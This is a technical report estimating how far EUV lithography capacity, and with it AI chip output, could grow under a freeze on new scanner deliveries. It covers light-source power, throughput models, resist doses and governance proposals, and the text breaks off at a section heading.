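# How far leading-edge chip output could grow without new EUV scanners

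## How EUV scanners limit leading-edge chip output

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on computer chips. A machine called a scanner projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, far shorter than older machines use. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV scanner in commercial use. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, and all of the most advanced AI chips now contain EUV-made parts, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history from Georgetown University.

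Only one company supplies EUV scanners, so restricting deliveries is an obvious way to limit the growth of computing power. But if deliveries stopped, chip factories could still increase output by making better use of the scanners they already have. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how large that increase could be.

### How a scanner prints a layer

Factories build chips in layers. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the cycle for each layer. The factory deposits a film on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The scanner prints the pattern. The factory then bakes and develops the resist, etches away the material the resist leaves bare, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. Finishing a wafer can take six months.

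To make EUV light, lasers hit each falling droplet of tin three times, first to spread it into the right shape and finally to heat it until it gives off the light, according to an interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, March 2026). Almost all materials absorb EUV light, so the scanner steers it with mirrors instead of lenses, each built from more than 100 thin layers (ASML, *Our business strategy*). The light bounces off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and further mirrors shrink the image onto the resist.

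Each image covers an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, called a field. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions while light projects the image across the field. The wafer then shifts, and the scanner exposes the next field. In ASML's rating test, a wafer has 96 fields, and a scanner that handles 220 wafers per hour takes about 16 seconds per wafer.

How fine a pattern the machine can draw follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

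smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide an angle of light the optics gather, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process. ASML's low-NA scanners have an aperture of 0.33 and resolve 13 nanometres. Its High-NA scanners have an aperture of 0.55 and resolve 8 nanometres. Both scanners have an implied k₁ of about 0.32, so the finer resolution comes from the larger aperture alone.

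Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the most advanced of which use 193-nanometre light, can also print small features if the chipmaker splits each pattern over several masks, but this takes many more steps. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that a 7-nanometre chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV.

### Dose, layers and passes

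Resist needs a certain amount of light energy per unit area, called the dose, to change properly. Dose is measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). At a given brightness, doubling the dose doubles the exposure time.

An EUV layer is a chip layer that the factory patterns with EUV. A wafer pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. Most EUV layers take one pass, but when features are too close together for one exposure, the chipmaker splits the pattern between two masks and the layer takes two passes. Passes are therefore the natural unit for a scanner's capacity and how much of it a chip uses.

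Logic chips, or processors, need many EUV passes. By Patel's count, a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them with EUV. EUV machines print the transistors and the dense wiring and connecting holes just above them, while DUV machines print the coarser layers. DRAM, the working memory that is also stacked beside AI processors as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has a simpler, repetitive structure, and its makers use EUV only for a few of the layers with the finest features.

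DRAM needs few EUV passes per wafer, but an AI data centre uses enough DRAM wafers for those passes to add up. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of data centre filled with Nvidia's Rubin processors needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM, with about 2 million EUV passes in all. The 3-nanometre wafers account for 1.1 million, or 20 each. Even if each 5-nanometre wafer also took 20 passes, nearly 800,000 would remain for the DRAM, or between four and five per wafer. Memory would then take roughly two-fifths of all the passes. Memory makers are buying scanners accordingly. Tom's Hardware reports a $7.9 billion order from SK hynix in 2026 for roughly 30 EUV systems over two years.

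### The machines and their number

A scanner's rated throughput is the number of wafers it processes per hour under ASML's test conditions. The ratings below come from *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML workshop slides, and from later figures from ASML and Tom's Hardware.

| Model | NA | First shipped | Rated wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 0.33 | by 2018 | 112 |
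| NXE:3400C | 0.33 | 2019 | 135 |
| NXE:3600D | 0.33 | 2021 | 160 |
| NXE:3800E | 0.33 | 2024 | 220, later 230 |
| NXE:3800F | 0.33 | planned for 2027 | 260 |
| EXE:5000 | 0.55 | 2023 | 110 |
| EXE:5200B | 0.55 | 2025 | 175 |
| EXE:5200C | 0.55 | planned for 2027–2028 | 190 |

ASML rates the throughput of its current NXE machines at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and that of its EXE machines at 50 mJ/cm², so the two families' ratings are not directly comparable. An EXE:5200B at 175 wafers per hour delivers about a third more light energy to its wafers each hour than an NXE:3800E at 220.

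Only ten high-NA scanners were running at four customers in September 2026, with three more on the way, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. Intel already uses them to print some layers of a commercial processor, as ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC, the largest maker of AI chips, around 2030. Until then, low-NA scanners will produce nearly all leading-edge output.

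ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025 and expects about 65 low-NA scanners for 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said that it planned 30% more capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would mean roughly 85 machines and then 110. By October, the company was seeking ways to go beyond the second 30%. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that supply in both years "will not fully meet the demand of our customers".

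Estimates of the installed stock are rougher. Patel put it at "something like 250 to 300" scanners in March 2026. Maas and colleagues counted 190 systems shipped by the end of March 2023, from the NXE:3400B onward. Adding the 48 from 2025, and assuming 42 a year (the 2021 figure) for the 21 months in between, gives about 310 at the end of 2025, though some of those machines may be in laboratories or idle. Adding the 65 for 2026 raises Patel's range to 315 to 365 and the shipment count to about 375, so around 350 is a reasonable guess for the stock at the end of 2026.

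Under the delivery plans, ASML would ship about 195 low-NA scanners in 2027 and 2028 combined. That is more than half the number now installed, and most of the new scanners would be faster than the average installed machine.

### What a delivery freeze would stop

A delivery freeze is a rule that would stop deliveries of new EUV scanners to all buyers but let installed ones keep running.

ASML could keep servicing installed scanners with spare parts and engineers, and could sell field upgrades, which are hardware or software that make a scanner more productive. Upgrades are already a big business. In the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen named them as the main reason revenue from installed machines came in €400 million above forecast. Governments could also forbid upgrades. There is a partial precedent in China, where ASML's installed systems are all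 DUV machines and current rules bar the company from raising their throughput by more than 1%, according to Tom's Hardware.

Lithography machines last long enough for owners to resell them. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and it sold 25 used systems, counting all types, in the first nine months of 2026. Reselling a scanner moves capacity from one company to another and raises the world total only if the machine had been idle.

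Customers could also finish installing machines that had already shipped. ASML assembles each scanner at its factory, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which Patel says takes many months. Intel cites six months and 250 engineers for an EXE:5200B. At 65 deliveries a year, each three months of installation time means about 16 more scanners would start work after the freeze began.

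No such rule exists, and the published proposals for international limits on AI do not contain one. Most of them propose tracking lithography machines or keeping them from certain buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that two include export controls on chipmaking equipment, along with caps on chip production.

One of the two is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It lists EUV scanners among the key inputs to monitor. The notes to a treaty version of the draft, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, give two reasons for stricter rules on equipment than on chips. An AI chip is useful for a few years but a factory can make chips for many, and a country might join the treaty, build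 up a chip industry and then leave. Only members could still buy scanners under this draft. If monitoring proves infeasible, the fallback is a ban on all new AI chips, which would make the number of scanners much less important.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several measures, including restricted access to EUV machines and factory inspections that could enforce a maximum number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes, among other measures, that inspectors check that factories have the capacity they claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control over chipmaking equipment and factories as the earliest point in the supply chain for enforcement, and one that governments can use now because export restrictions on EUV are already in force.

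PauseAI (2025) protested in Amsterdam to demand that ASML stop supplying developers of superintelligence. In a Dutch newspaper, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed that only organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely should be able to buy the most advanced scanners. van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, replied that only international agreements can meaningfully restrain AI. All of these rules select among buyers or act on the chips, whereas a freeze would limit the number of scanners regardless of who owned them.

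### From scanners to computing power

The steps from a scanner to a year's supply of AI computing power multiply together:

**AI compute per year = scanners × rated throughput × hours × fraction of the rated rate achieved × share of passes given to AI chips ÷ passes per wafer × good chips per wafer × compute per chip**

"Hours" means the time in a year that a scanner is working and exposing production wafers. The first four terms give the number of passes the world's scanners complete. Leading-edge wafer output is that number divided by passes per wafer, leaving out the share for AI. This output can change quite differently from AI compute. "AI chip" here means only the processor. The memory beside it uses its own passes, which lowers the share.

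Patel assumes that a scanner exposes about 75 wafers per hour in practice, a third of the NXE:3800E's rating, and is available 90% of the time. It can then make about 590,000 passes a year. At 20 passes per wafer, that is enough for nearly 30,000 wafers, or the main processor wafers for about half a gigawatt. With memory and the other chips included, a gigawatt takes about three and a half scanners. Patel says he leaves out improvements in throughput per machine to keep the calculation simple. Without new scanners, those improvements would account for much of any growth in output.

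A freeze on new EUV scanners would cap the first term, the number of scanners, which could still fall as machines wear out. It would partly limit the second, their rated throughput. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, a 1,000-watt light source should allow 330 wafers per hour by 2030. Chipmakers could not get new models, including any built around that light source, but upgrades could still raise the rated throughput of older machines. The freeze would not limit the other six terms.

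The share of EUV capacity used for AI could still rise substantially. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt, that would occupy 70 machines, perhaps a quarter of the stock at the start of the year. The figure is crude because it leaves out other countries and treats all the chips as Rubin, but a good part of the world's EUV capacity evidently still goes to phones, computers and other products.

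Small gains also compound. If each of the seven terms after the first improved by 10%, AI compute would grow by 95% without any new scanners. But the terms are not independent, so improving one can worsen another. For example, a newer manufacturing process may put more compute on each chip but also need more passes per wafer.

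## Light-source power and wafers per hour

A scanner's rated throughput depends on how quickly its light source can deliver the dose and how quickly the machine can move masks and wafers between exposures. ASML has improved both, and the rated throughput of its low-NA scanners has roughly doubled since the NXE:3400B. A 1,000-watt source the company demonstrated in 2026 could eventually add another 50%. But a brighter source shortens only the exposure time, so throughput rises more slowly than power.

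### How the source turns tin into light

ASML says neither lamps nor lasers can produce 13.5-nanometre light directly, so it makes the light by heating tin with lasers. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, a 2017 paper by ASML engineers Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, gives the fullest public description of the process.

A droplet generator pushes out a thin jet of molten tin. The jet breaks into about 5 million droplets a second, which merge, roughly 100 at a time, into 50,000 larger ones up to 30 micrometres across. Each larger droplet is still much smaller than the main laser beam, so a weaker laser pulse hits it first and spreads it into a wider, thinner target. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, then heats the tin into a plasma, a gas of ions and free electrons, which gives off EUV light in all directions. A curved mirror called the collector gathers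 some of this light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. Engineers measure source power at that opening, so a 250-watt source sends 250 watts of EUV light into the scanner.

Scanners in factories today use two pulses per droplet. The 1,000-watt source uses the three pulses that Patel describes, but no shipping machine has that source yet, according to Tom's Hardware.

Very little of the laser's energy reaches the wafer. In the 2017 sources, the plasma converted about 5% of it into usable EUV light, so a 20-kilowatt laser produced about 1,000 watts. A typical collector covered 44% of the sphere around the plasma. Hydrogen gas in the chamber absorbed 20–30% of the light, and the collector, like other EUV mirrors, reflected less than 70% of the light that hit it. After these losses, about 200 watts entered the scanner.

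The light then reflects about ten more times before it reaches the wafer. If each surface reflects 67% of the light, about 2% (0.67¹⁰) gets through. In practice the share was lower, partly because 67% is a mirror's peak reflectivity. Fomenkov and colleagues estimated that a 200-watt source put about 0.55 watts on the wafer, or 0.28% of the source power and about 1/36,000 of the laser power.

Early progress came from better conversion as well as stronger lasers. The first sources at customers, from 2010 and 2011, had no shaping pulse, converted 0.8% of the laser energy that hit the droplets into EUV light, and delivered only 10 watts. They also held nearly half their output in reserve to keep the dose steady, since critical features tolerate a dose error of only a few percent. Adding the shaping pulse raised conversion to about 2.5%, and better control of the main pulse and the target's shape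 later raised it above 5%. By early 2016, a test source had run at 210 watts for an hour.

### Why twice the power gives less than twice the wafers

A simple model of the time a scanner spends on each wafer is:

**time per wafer = fields × (dose × field area ÷ power at the wafer + stepping time) + wafer-exchange time**

At the rating test's dose of 30 mJ/cm², a full field of 8.58 cm² needs 257 millijoules of light, and a wafer with 96 fields needs 24.7 joules. Some fields hang over the wafer's edge, but the model assumes the scanner spends as long on them as on the others.

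ASML does not publish the power at the wafer or the stepping and exchange times, but its throughput ratings allow an estimate of the exposure time. Maas and colleagues give rough source powers of 250 watts for the NXE:3400C and 350 watts for the NXE:3600D. The machines are rated at 135 and 160 wafers per hour, or 26.7 and 22.5 seconds per wafer. If both take equally long to step and exchange wafers, the 4.2-second difference is all exposure time. If the same share of source power also reaches the wafer in each, exposure time is inversely proportional to source power, so it would have fallen from 14.6 seconds to 10.4, with 12.1 seconds left for everything else.

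Delivering 24.7 joules in 14.6 seconds takes 1.7 watts at the wafer, or about 0.7% of the source power. The 2017 figure of 0.28% cannot be right for current machines. At that share, a 500-watt scanner would need 18 seconds just to expose a wafer, but an NXE:3800E takes 16.4 seconds per wafer in total.

The table applies the 0.7% share to each model. The 600 watts for the NXE:3800F is an assumption, and the last row is ASML's target for a scanner with the new source. Some rows are off by a tenth of a second because of rounding.

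| Scanner | Source power (watts) | Rated wafers per hour | Seconds per wafer | Exposure (seconds) | Everything else (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 250 | 112 | 32.1 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| NXE:3400C | 250 | 135 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| NXE:3600D | 350 | 160 | 22.5 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| NXE:3800E | 500 | 220 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| NXE:3800F | 600 | 260 | 13.8 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Future scanner | 1,000 | 330 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

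From the NXE:3400B to the NXE:3800E, power doubled and throughput almost doubled too. That was possible only because the time spent on everything else also fell by about half. (Some of the early improvement may have come from optics that pass more light, which the model would wrongly count as faster movement.)

If ASML doubled the power of an NXE:3800E to 1,000 watts and changed nothing else, exposing each wafer would take 3.6 seconds instead of 7.3. The whole cycle would take 12.7 seconds per wafer, and throughput would rise by 29%, to 283 wafers per hour. Even with unlimited power, throughput would be just under 400 wafers per hour.

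These figures are approximate because the source powers are rounded and the NXE:3600D exchanges wafers somewhat faster than its predecessor. ASML's target of raising throughput from 220 to 330 wafers per hour puts an upper limit on the gain from doubling the power. If the whole increase came from power, exposure would take 10.9 of the NXE:3800E's 16.4 seconds per wafer. But ASML also plans to make the scanner move faster, so doubling the power alone must raise throughput by less than 50%. A gain of 30–40% is a reasonable estimate for this test, and it would be larger at higher doses, where exposure takes up more of the cycle.

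### The power roadmap

By 2018, ASML had raised source power from 100 watts to 250 (Purvis, Fomenkov et al., 2018), which made high-volume production possible. The NXE:3600D then gained a stronger laser and better control of the plasma. In late 2022, ASML ran one with a more reflective collector at 185 wafers per hour, above its rated 160.

The NXE:3800E needed changes throughout the machine. ASML planned to introduce it with a 400-watt source and then move to more than 500 watts. At 400 watts, the model gives about 198 wafers per hour. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, 2024) attributes the extra power to improvements in the droplet generator, drive laser, collector and plasma controls. Maas and colleagues report that faster and more frequent droplets raised conversion efficiency by 10% in tests. The scanner also got faster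 stages (the moving platforms that carry the mask and wafer) and a faster wafer handler.

Recent gains have been smaller. ASML said in an April 2026 interview that it had increased the NXE:3800E's throughput from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, which takes 0.7 seconds off each wafer (ASML, 2026). It also raised the specified throughput of the coming NXE:3800F from 250 to 260, which chief executive Christophe Fouquet said would help with capacity around 2028. ASML's next target is 330 wafers per hour with the 1,000-watt source.

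### The 1,000-watt demonstration

Reuters reported on 23 February 2026 that ASML researchers had produced 1,000 watts of EUV light, up from 600. ASML ran the tests at its San Diego site in 2025, on a low-NA system, according to heise online. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, told Reuters that the system produced this power "under all the same requirements that you could see at a customer" and that the result was not a brief stunt.

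The new source uses about 100,000 tin droplets a second and shapes each one with two weaker pulses, instead of one, before the main pulse. Tom's Hardware reports that the main pulse still comes from a carbon dioxide laser with a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, while the two shaping pulses come from other lasers with a wavelength of about 1 micrometre.

Reuters and heise online put the current droplet rate at about 50,000 a second, while van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, gives 60,000. The higher figure may refer to newer sources, since ASML raised the rate for the NXE:3800E. A 600-watt source delivers 12 millijoules of EUV light to the scanner per droplet at 50,000 droplets a second, or 10 at 60,000. The new 1,000-watt source also delivers 10 millijoules per droplet, at 100,000 droplets a second, so its extra power comes entirely from using more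 droplets. The additional shaping pulse and stronger laser pulses appear to keep the light per droplet from falling much, if at all.

Doubling the droplet rate is difficult because the plasma from one droplet can distort the next. The 2017 source produced 50,000 droplets a second and kept them 1.5 millimetres apart, so they travelled at 75 metres per second. Keeping the same gap at 100,000 a second would require a speed of 150 metres per second, but droplet generators at the time typically reached 60 to 120. The new source therefore depends on a new generator, which an ASML spokesperson told Tom's Hardware was still years from commercial use.

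The demonstration proved that the light source works, but 330 wafers per hour remains a target for a complete scanner. A spokesperson told heise online that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one, and that other parts of the machine needed adjusting. In another report, however, ASML confirmed to van Gerven that no obstacles to industrializing the source remained. Both statements can be true if the remaining work is engineering rather than unsolved physics, but that work will still take years.

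Press reports in February gave 2030 as the date for 330 wafers per hour, but Fouquet said 2031 in the April transcript. Under a delivery freeze, any gain would depend on fitting the source to older scanners, which ASML has not confirmed it could do.

### What limits the use of more power

**Stage speed.** A brighter source delivers the dose sooner, so the mask and wafer must move faster during each exposure. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the mask travels 132 millimetres for each 33-millimetre field. In the model, an NXE:3800E exposes a field in 76 milliseconds, with the mask moving at about 1.7 metres per second. At 1,000 watts, the mask would need to move at about 3.5 metres per second, then stop and reverse for the next field.

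Higher speeds also require harder acceleration, or the machine will lose the time it saved to speeding up and slowing down. For the NXE:3800E, ASML tested the upper part of the scanner through more than 50 million cycles at higher acceleration. If one cycle corresponds to one field, that is about 520,000 wafers, or nearly a year's work for a busy scanner. Storms (2025) lists stage performance and system architecture, along with source power, as key elements of ASML's EUV roadmap for the next decade and beyond.

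Mirrors turn the light they do not reflect into heat. If 1,000 watts enter the scanner and each mirror reflects 67%, the first absorbs 330 watts and the second about 220. After ten reflections, the optics and mask have absorbed more than 980 watts. Warm mirrors change shape slightly and distort the image. *Sub-10 nm EUV Lithography at 1000 W power* (van de Kerkhof, 2023) lists better heating and cooling of the mask, wafer and optics among the challenges of a 1,000-watt scanner. Stronger light also creates more plasma inside the scanner and requires tighter control of stray particles.

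The permitted misalignment between layers printed by different scanners fell from 1.5 nanometres for the NXE:3400C to 0.9 for the NXE:3800E. To meet the tighter limit at higher power, ASML added adjustable optics that compensate for mirror heating and made the mask clamp more thermally stable.

The collector mirror sits close to the exploding tin, which gradually coats it and makes it less reflective. Hydrogen in the chamber slows the fastest particles and reacts with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. Some of the stannane breaks down on the way out and leaves its tin on the walls or the collector. Adding more hydrogen helps protect the mirror, but the gas also absorbs EUV light. A more powerful plasma makes the mirror harder to protect because it heats the hydrogen and thins it out between the plasma and the mirror.

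Fomenkov and colleagues reported collectors that lasted for more than 100 billion pulses. Firing continuously, a source reaches 100 billion pulses in about 23 days at 50,000 droplets a second, and in less than 12 days at 100,000. Their goal was 30,000 hours, or 5.4 trillion pulses at the lower rate. Collectors have probably improved a great deal since 2017, but doubling the droplet rate halves the life of any collector that wears out after a fixed number of pulses.

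Before it is replaced, a dirty collector also slows the scanner. ASML specifies the NXE:3800E's throughput with a clean collector. If the collector lost a fifth of its reflectivity, exposing a wafer would take 9.1 seconds instead of 7.3, and the model's throughput would fall from 220 to 198 wafers per hour.

Chipmakers can stretch a thin film called a pellicle over the mask so that stray particles land on the film, where they are out of focus and don't print onto the chips. Because EUV masks reflect light, the light crosses the film twice. A pellicle that transmits 90% of the light per pass lets through 81% overall, and one that transmits 94% lets through 88%. For an NXE:3800E whose rated throughput assumes no pellicle, the model gives about 199 wafers per hour with the 90% film and 208 with the 94% film.

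The pellicle must also survive the heat. The roadmap Maas and colleagues presented in 2023 moves from silicon-based films to composites, then to advanced materials such as carbon nanotubes for sources above 600 watts. Van de Kerkhof lists pellicles that can withstand 1,000 watts as an unsolved challenge. In 2026, researchers at South Korea's Pohang Accelerator Laboratory were still testing how well nanotube films transmit light and tolerate heat, according to EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts*.

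### Projections beyond 1,000 watts

Purvis told Reuters that ASML sees "a reasonably clear path toward 1,500 watts" and no fundamental reason it could not reach 2,000. Van Gerven reports a projection that throughput will eventually reach 400–500 wafers per hour. Neither projection has a published date.

Raising EUV power requires, among other things, more laser power. TRUMPF, the German supplier of the drive lasers, has developed a more efficient carbon dioxide laser that it says can support the 100,000-pulse rate of the 1,000-watt source. Its engineers and their partners are also working on solid-state lasers with a wavelength of 2 micrometres. They argue in the workshop abstracts that carbon dioxide lasers have heat problems and convert too little electricity into light, and that solid-state lasers could eventually raise EUV power far above 1,000 watts.

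Even then, the scanner would have to move faster to reach the top of the projected range. If ASML achieves 330 wafers per hour at 1,000 watts, with 7.3 seconds per wafer spent on everything except exposure, raising the power to 1,500 watts would give about 370 wafers per hour, and 2,000 watts just under 400. The scanner could not reach 500 at any power unless ASML also shortened those 7.3 seconds. If exposure instead takes up as much of today's cycle as ASML's target allows, 2,000 watts would give about 440.

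## More sensitive photoresists and lower doses

Chipmakers can also shorten exposures on scanners already installed by using a more sensitive photoresist, which needs a smaller dose. Resists come from chemical and equipment companies other than ASML, so a delivery freeze would not stop chipmakers from buying better ones. But at a lower dose, fewer photons form each feature, which makes printing errors more likely.

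### How light becomes a pattern

An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts of energy, 14 times as much as a photon from a 193-nanometre DUV machine, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). A DUV photon causes a chemical reaction directly, while an EUV photon knocks an electron out of an atom in the resist. According to *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026), collisions then free a shower of slower electrons within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and these electrons cause much of the chemical change that makes the resist easier or harder to dissolve.

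In chemically amplified resists, the electrons release acid from molecules called photoacid generators. During a bake after exposure, each acid molecule sets off many reactions that change how the surrounding polymer dissolves. The resist therefore needs fewer photons, but the acid also spreads and blurs the pattern. These resists are still the most common, according to *More is not always better* (2026).

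Metal-oxide resists consist of tiny clusters of metal, usually tin, and oxygen, surrounded by organic groups. Exposure strips off some of these groups, the clusters bond together, and the exposed area becomes hard to dissolve. The metal absorbs EUV light strongly. An analysis on the chip-industry site SemiWiki gives an absorption coefficient of 20 per micrometre, compared with 5 for older resists, so a 30-nanometre film would absorb 45% of the light instead of 14%.

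Metal-oxide resists also produce sharper patterns. *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) reports simulations in which electrons travelled several nanometres through a chemically amplified resist but a shorter distance through a metal-oxide one. In tests with a High-NA scanner, imec, a Belgian chip research centre, printed 16-nanometre features in chemically amplified resist and 10-nanometre features in metal oxide, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms*. However, the metal can contaminate other equipment, and delays or changes in the surrounding air can alter the size of the printed features.

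Factories normally spread resist on the wafer as a liquid and develop it with another liquid. Lam Research, an American equipment maker, sells a metal-organic resist called Aether that the factory deposits from vapour and develops with plasma. It absorbs three to five times as much EUV light as carbon-based resists, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM and Lam Research team up on High NA EUV dry resist*. Dry development avoids the surface tension that can pull narrow lines over as a liquid dries. Silicon Semiconductor's *Accelerating production of next generation DRAM* reports that a leading memory maker has chosen Aether for its most advanced DRAM.

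### Photon statistics

A dose of 30 mJ/cm² delivers an average of about 20 photons per square nanometre, and 60 mJ/cm² delivers about 41. The number of photons that land in a given area follows a Poisson distribution, so if the average is N, the standard deviation is √N, or 1/√N as a fraction of the average.

The table applies this to a square 5 nanometres on a side. SemiWiki estimates that blur evens out the exposure over roughly that distance. The table assumes a film 30 nanometres thick with the absorption coefficients above. The last two rows matter most because only absorbed photons change the resist.

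| Photons in a 5 × 5 nm square | At 30 mJ/cm² | At 60 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 509 ± 4.4% | 1,018 ± 3.1% |
| Absorbed, chemically amplified resist | 71 ± 12% | 142 ± 8.4% |
| Absorbed, metal-oxide resist | 230 ± 6.6% | 459 ± 4.7% |

Halving the dose increases the relative variation in photon count by 41%, which roughens the edges of features. At the edge of a line, the light fades gradually from bright to dark, and the printed edge forms where the exposure crosses a threshold. Where a few photons too many or too few arrive, that point shifts and the edge becomes uneven.

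Larger deviations cause outright failures, in which a hole can fail to open, a line can break, or two neighbouring lines can merge. A chip has billions of features, so even very rare deviations matter. The least exposed of a billion squares of chemically amplified resist would absorb about 26 photons at 30 mJ/cm², or 37% of the average at that dose. At 60 mJ/cm² it would absorb about 76, or 54% of the average. The true variation is larger because the electrons and the resist's molecules add randomness.

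In *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process*, Frederick Chen analyses parts-per-million failures in vias, the vertical holes that connect wiring layers. Even one failure per million would leave a thousand bad vias in a chip with a billion of them, so working chips need a far lower rate. In an imec yield model described on SemiWiki, the defect density per EUV exposure rises steeply once the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, falls below about 40 nanometres.

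### Resolution, roughness and sensitivity

Chipmakers want a resist that prints fine features with smooth edges at a low dose, but improving one of these properties usually worsens another. Shrinking a feature by 30% in both directions halves its area, so it needs twice the dose to receive the same number of photons. More acid diffusion smooths out random variation but blurs fine features. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) notes that engineers first identified this trade-off in DUV resists and that it may not work quite the same way in EUV.

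Stronger absorption helps, but finer features also need thinner films, because tall, narrow lines fall over, and a thinner film absorbs less light. The absorption coefficient of a metal-oxide resist is four times that of a chemically amplified one, but a 20-nanometre metal-oxide film absorbs 33% of the light, only 1.8 times the 18% absorbed by a 40-nanometre chemically amplified film. A sharper resist also averages the photons over a smaller area, so it needs more photons per unit area.

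*Challenges and limits* makes this point with a simple model that divides a 20-nanometre film into cubes, each the size of the region that one photon changes. To print a solid feature, every cube must absorb a photon. If the film absorbs 63% of the light, cubes 1 nanometre wide need about 47 mJ/cm², and cubes half as wide need eight times as much. These doses don't allow for random variation. Resists built in vertical columns could ease the problem, because halving the width would then require four times the dose instead of eight.

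Raising the dose has limits too. According to another SemiWiki analysis, tin-based resists lose at least 10% of their carbon at 50 mJ/cm², and this damage may affect how they dissolve. The alternative is to split a dense pattern between two masks. In the throughput model, two passes at 30 mJ/cm² on an NXE:3800E take as long as one pass at about 97 mJ/cm², so a single high-dose exposure, if it works, is usually the better use of the scanner.

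### Which doses factories use

Chipmakers rarely disclose the dose for each layer, so the evidence is indirect. ASML's test dose has risen from 20 mJ/cm² for early EUV scanners to 30 for today's low-NA machines and 50 for High-NA ones. The increase suggests that chipmakers typically need higher doses than before, though the test doses are not production doses.

The best public projection comes from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and research institutes compile. In 2022 it projected that doses would have to rise about threefold over four nodes to control random variation, and IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) described this projection as "on track". A threefold rise is about 32% per node, so a layer that started at 30 mJ/cm² would need roughly 39, 52, 68 and then 90 mJ/cm² over the next four nodes. *Challenges and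 limits* likewise expected doses near or above 100 mJ/cm² "in the near future". A dose of 60 mJ/cm² is therefore plausible for a demanding layer today, while easier layers probably need less.

The projection allows for better resists. An earlier paper on the method, *Projecting EUV photo-speeds for future logic nodes* (2020), assumed that chipmakers use the fastest resist that still meets their requirements. If so, factories have little room to lower the dose without improving the process.

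TSMC doubled the number of wafers each EUV scanner processed per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by optimizing doses and resists, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. Shorter service times and less downtime also contributed, so the share due to dose is unclear.

In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) inferred from SK hynix's large scanner order that each machine exposes fewer than about 50 wafers per hour, and named very high doses as a likely cause. But in the throughput model, an NXE:3800E would slow to 50 wafers per hour only at about 260 mJ/cm², far above any dose discussed here. Chen also suggested low uptime or utilization, which is more plausible. The estimate itself is uncertain because it assumes that half of about 40 machines will serve one product.

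### What a 20% lower dose is worth

On a layer printed at 60 mJ/cm², twice the dose used to rate the scanner's throughput, an NXE:3800E's exposure time doubles to 14.6 seconds per wafer. Everything else still takes 9.1 seconds, so the scanner processes one wafer every 23.7 seconds, or 152 per hour. Cutting the dose by 20%, to 48 mJ/cm², shortens exposure to 11.7 seconds and raises throughput by 14%, to 174 wafers per hour.

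The same dose cut raises throughput by 10% on a layer that starts at 30 mJ/cm², and by about 16% on one that starts at 60 mJ/cm² on the slower NXE:3400C. The gain in the main example would be 19% if exposure took up as much of the NXE:3800E's cycle as ASML's targets allow.

A separate throughput curve supports the model. For an NXE:3400C with a 300-watt source, SemiWiki reports 140 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² and 100 at 53 mJ/cm². Those two points imply that everything except exposure takes 12.3 seconds per wafer, close to the model's 12.1 seconds for that machine.

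### Ways to cut the dose

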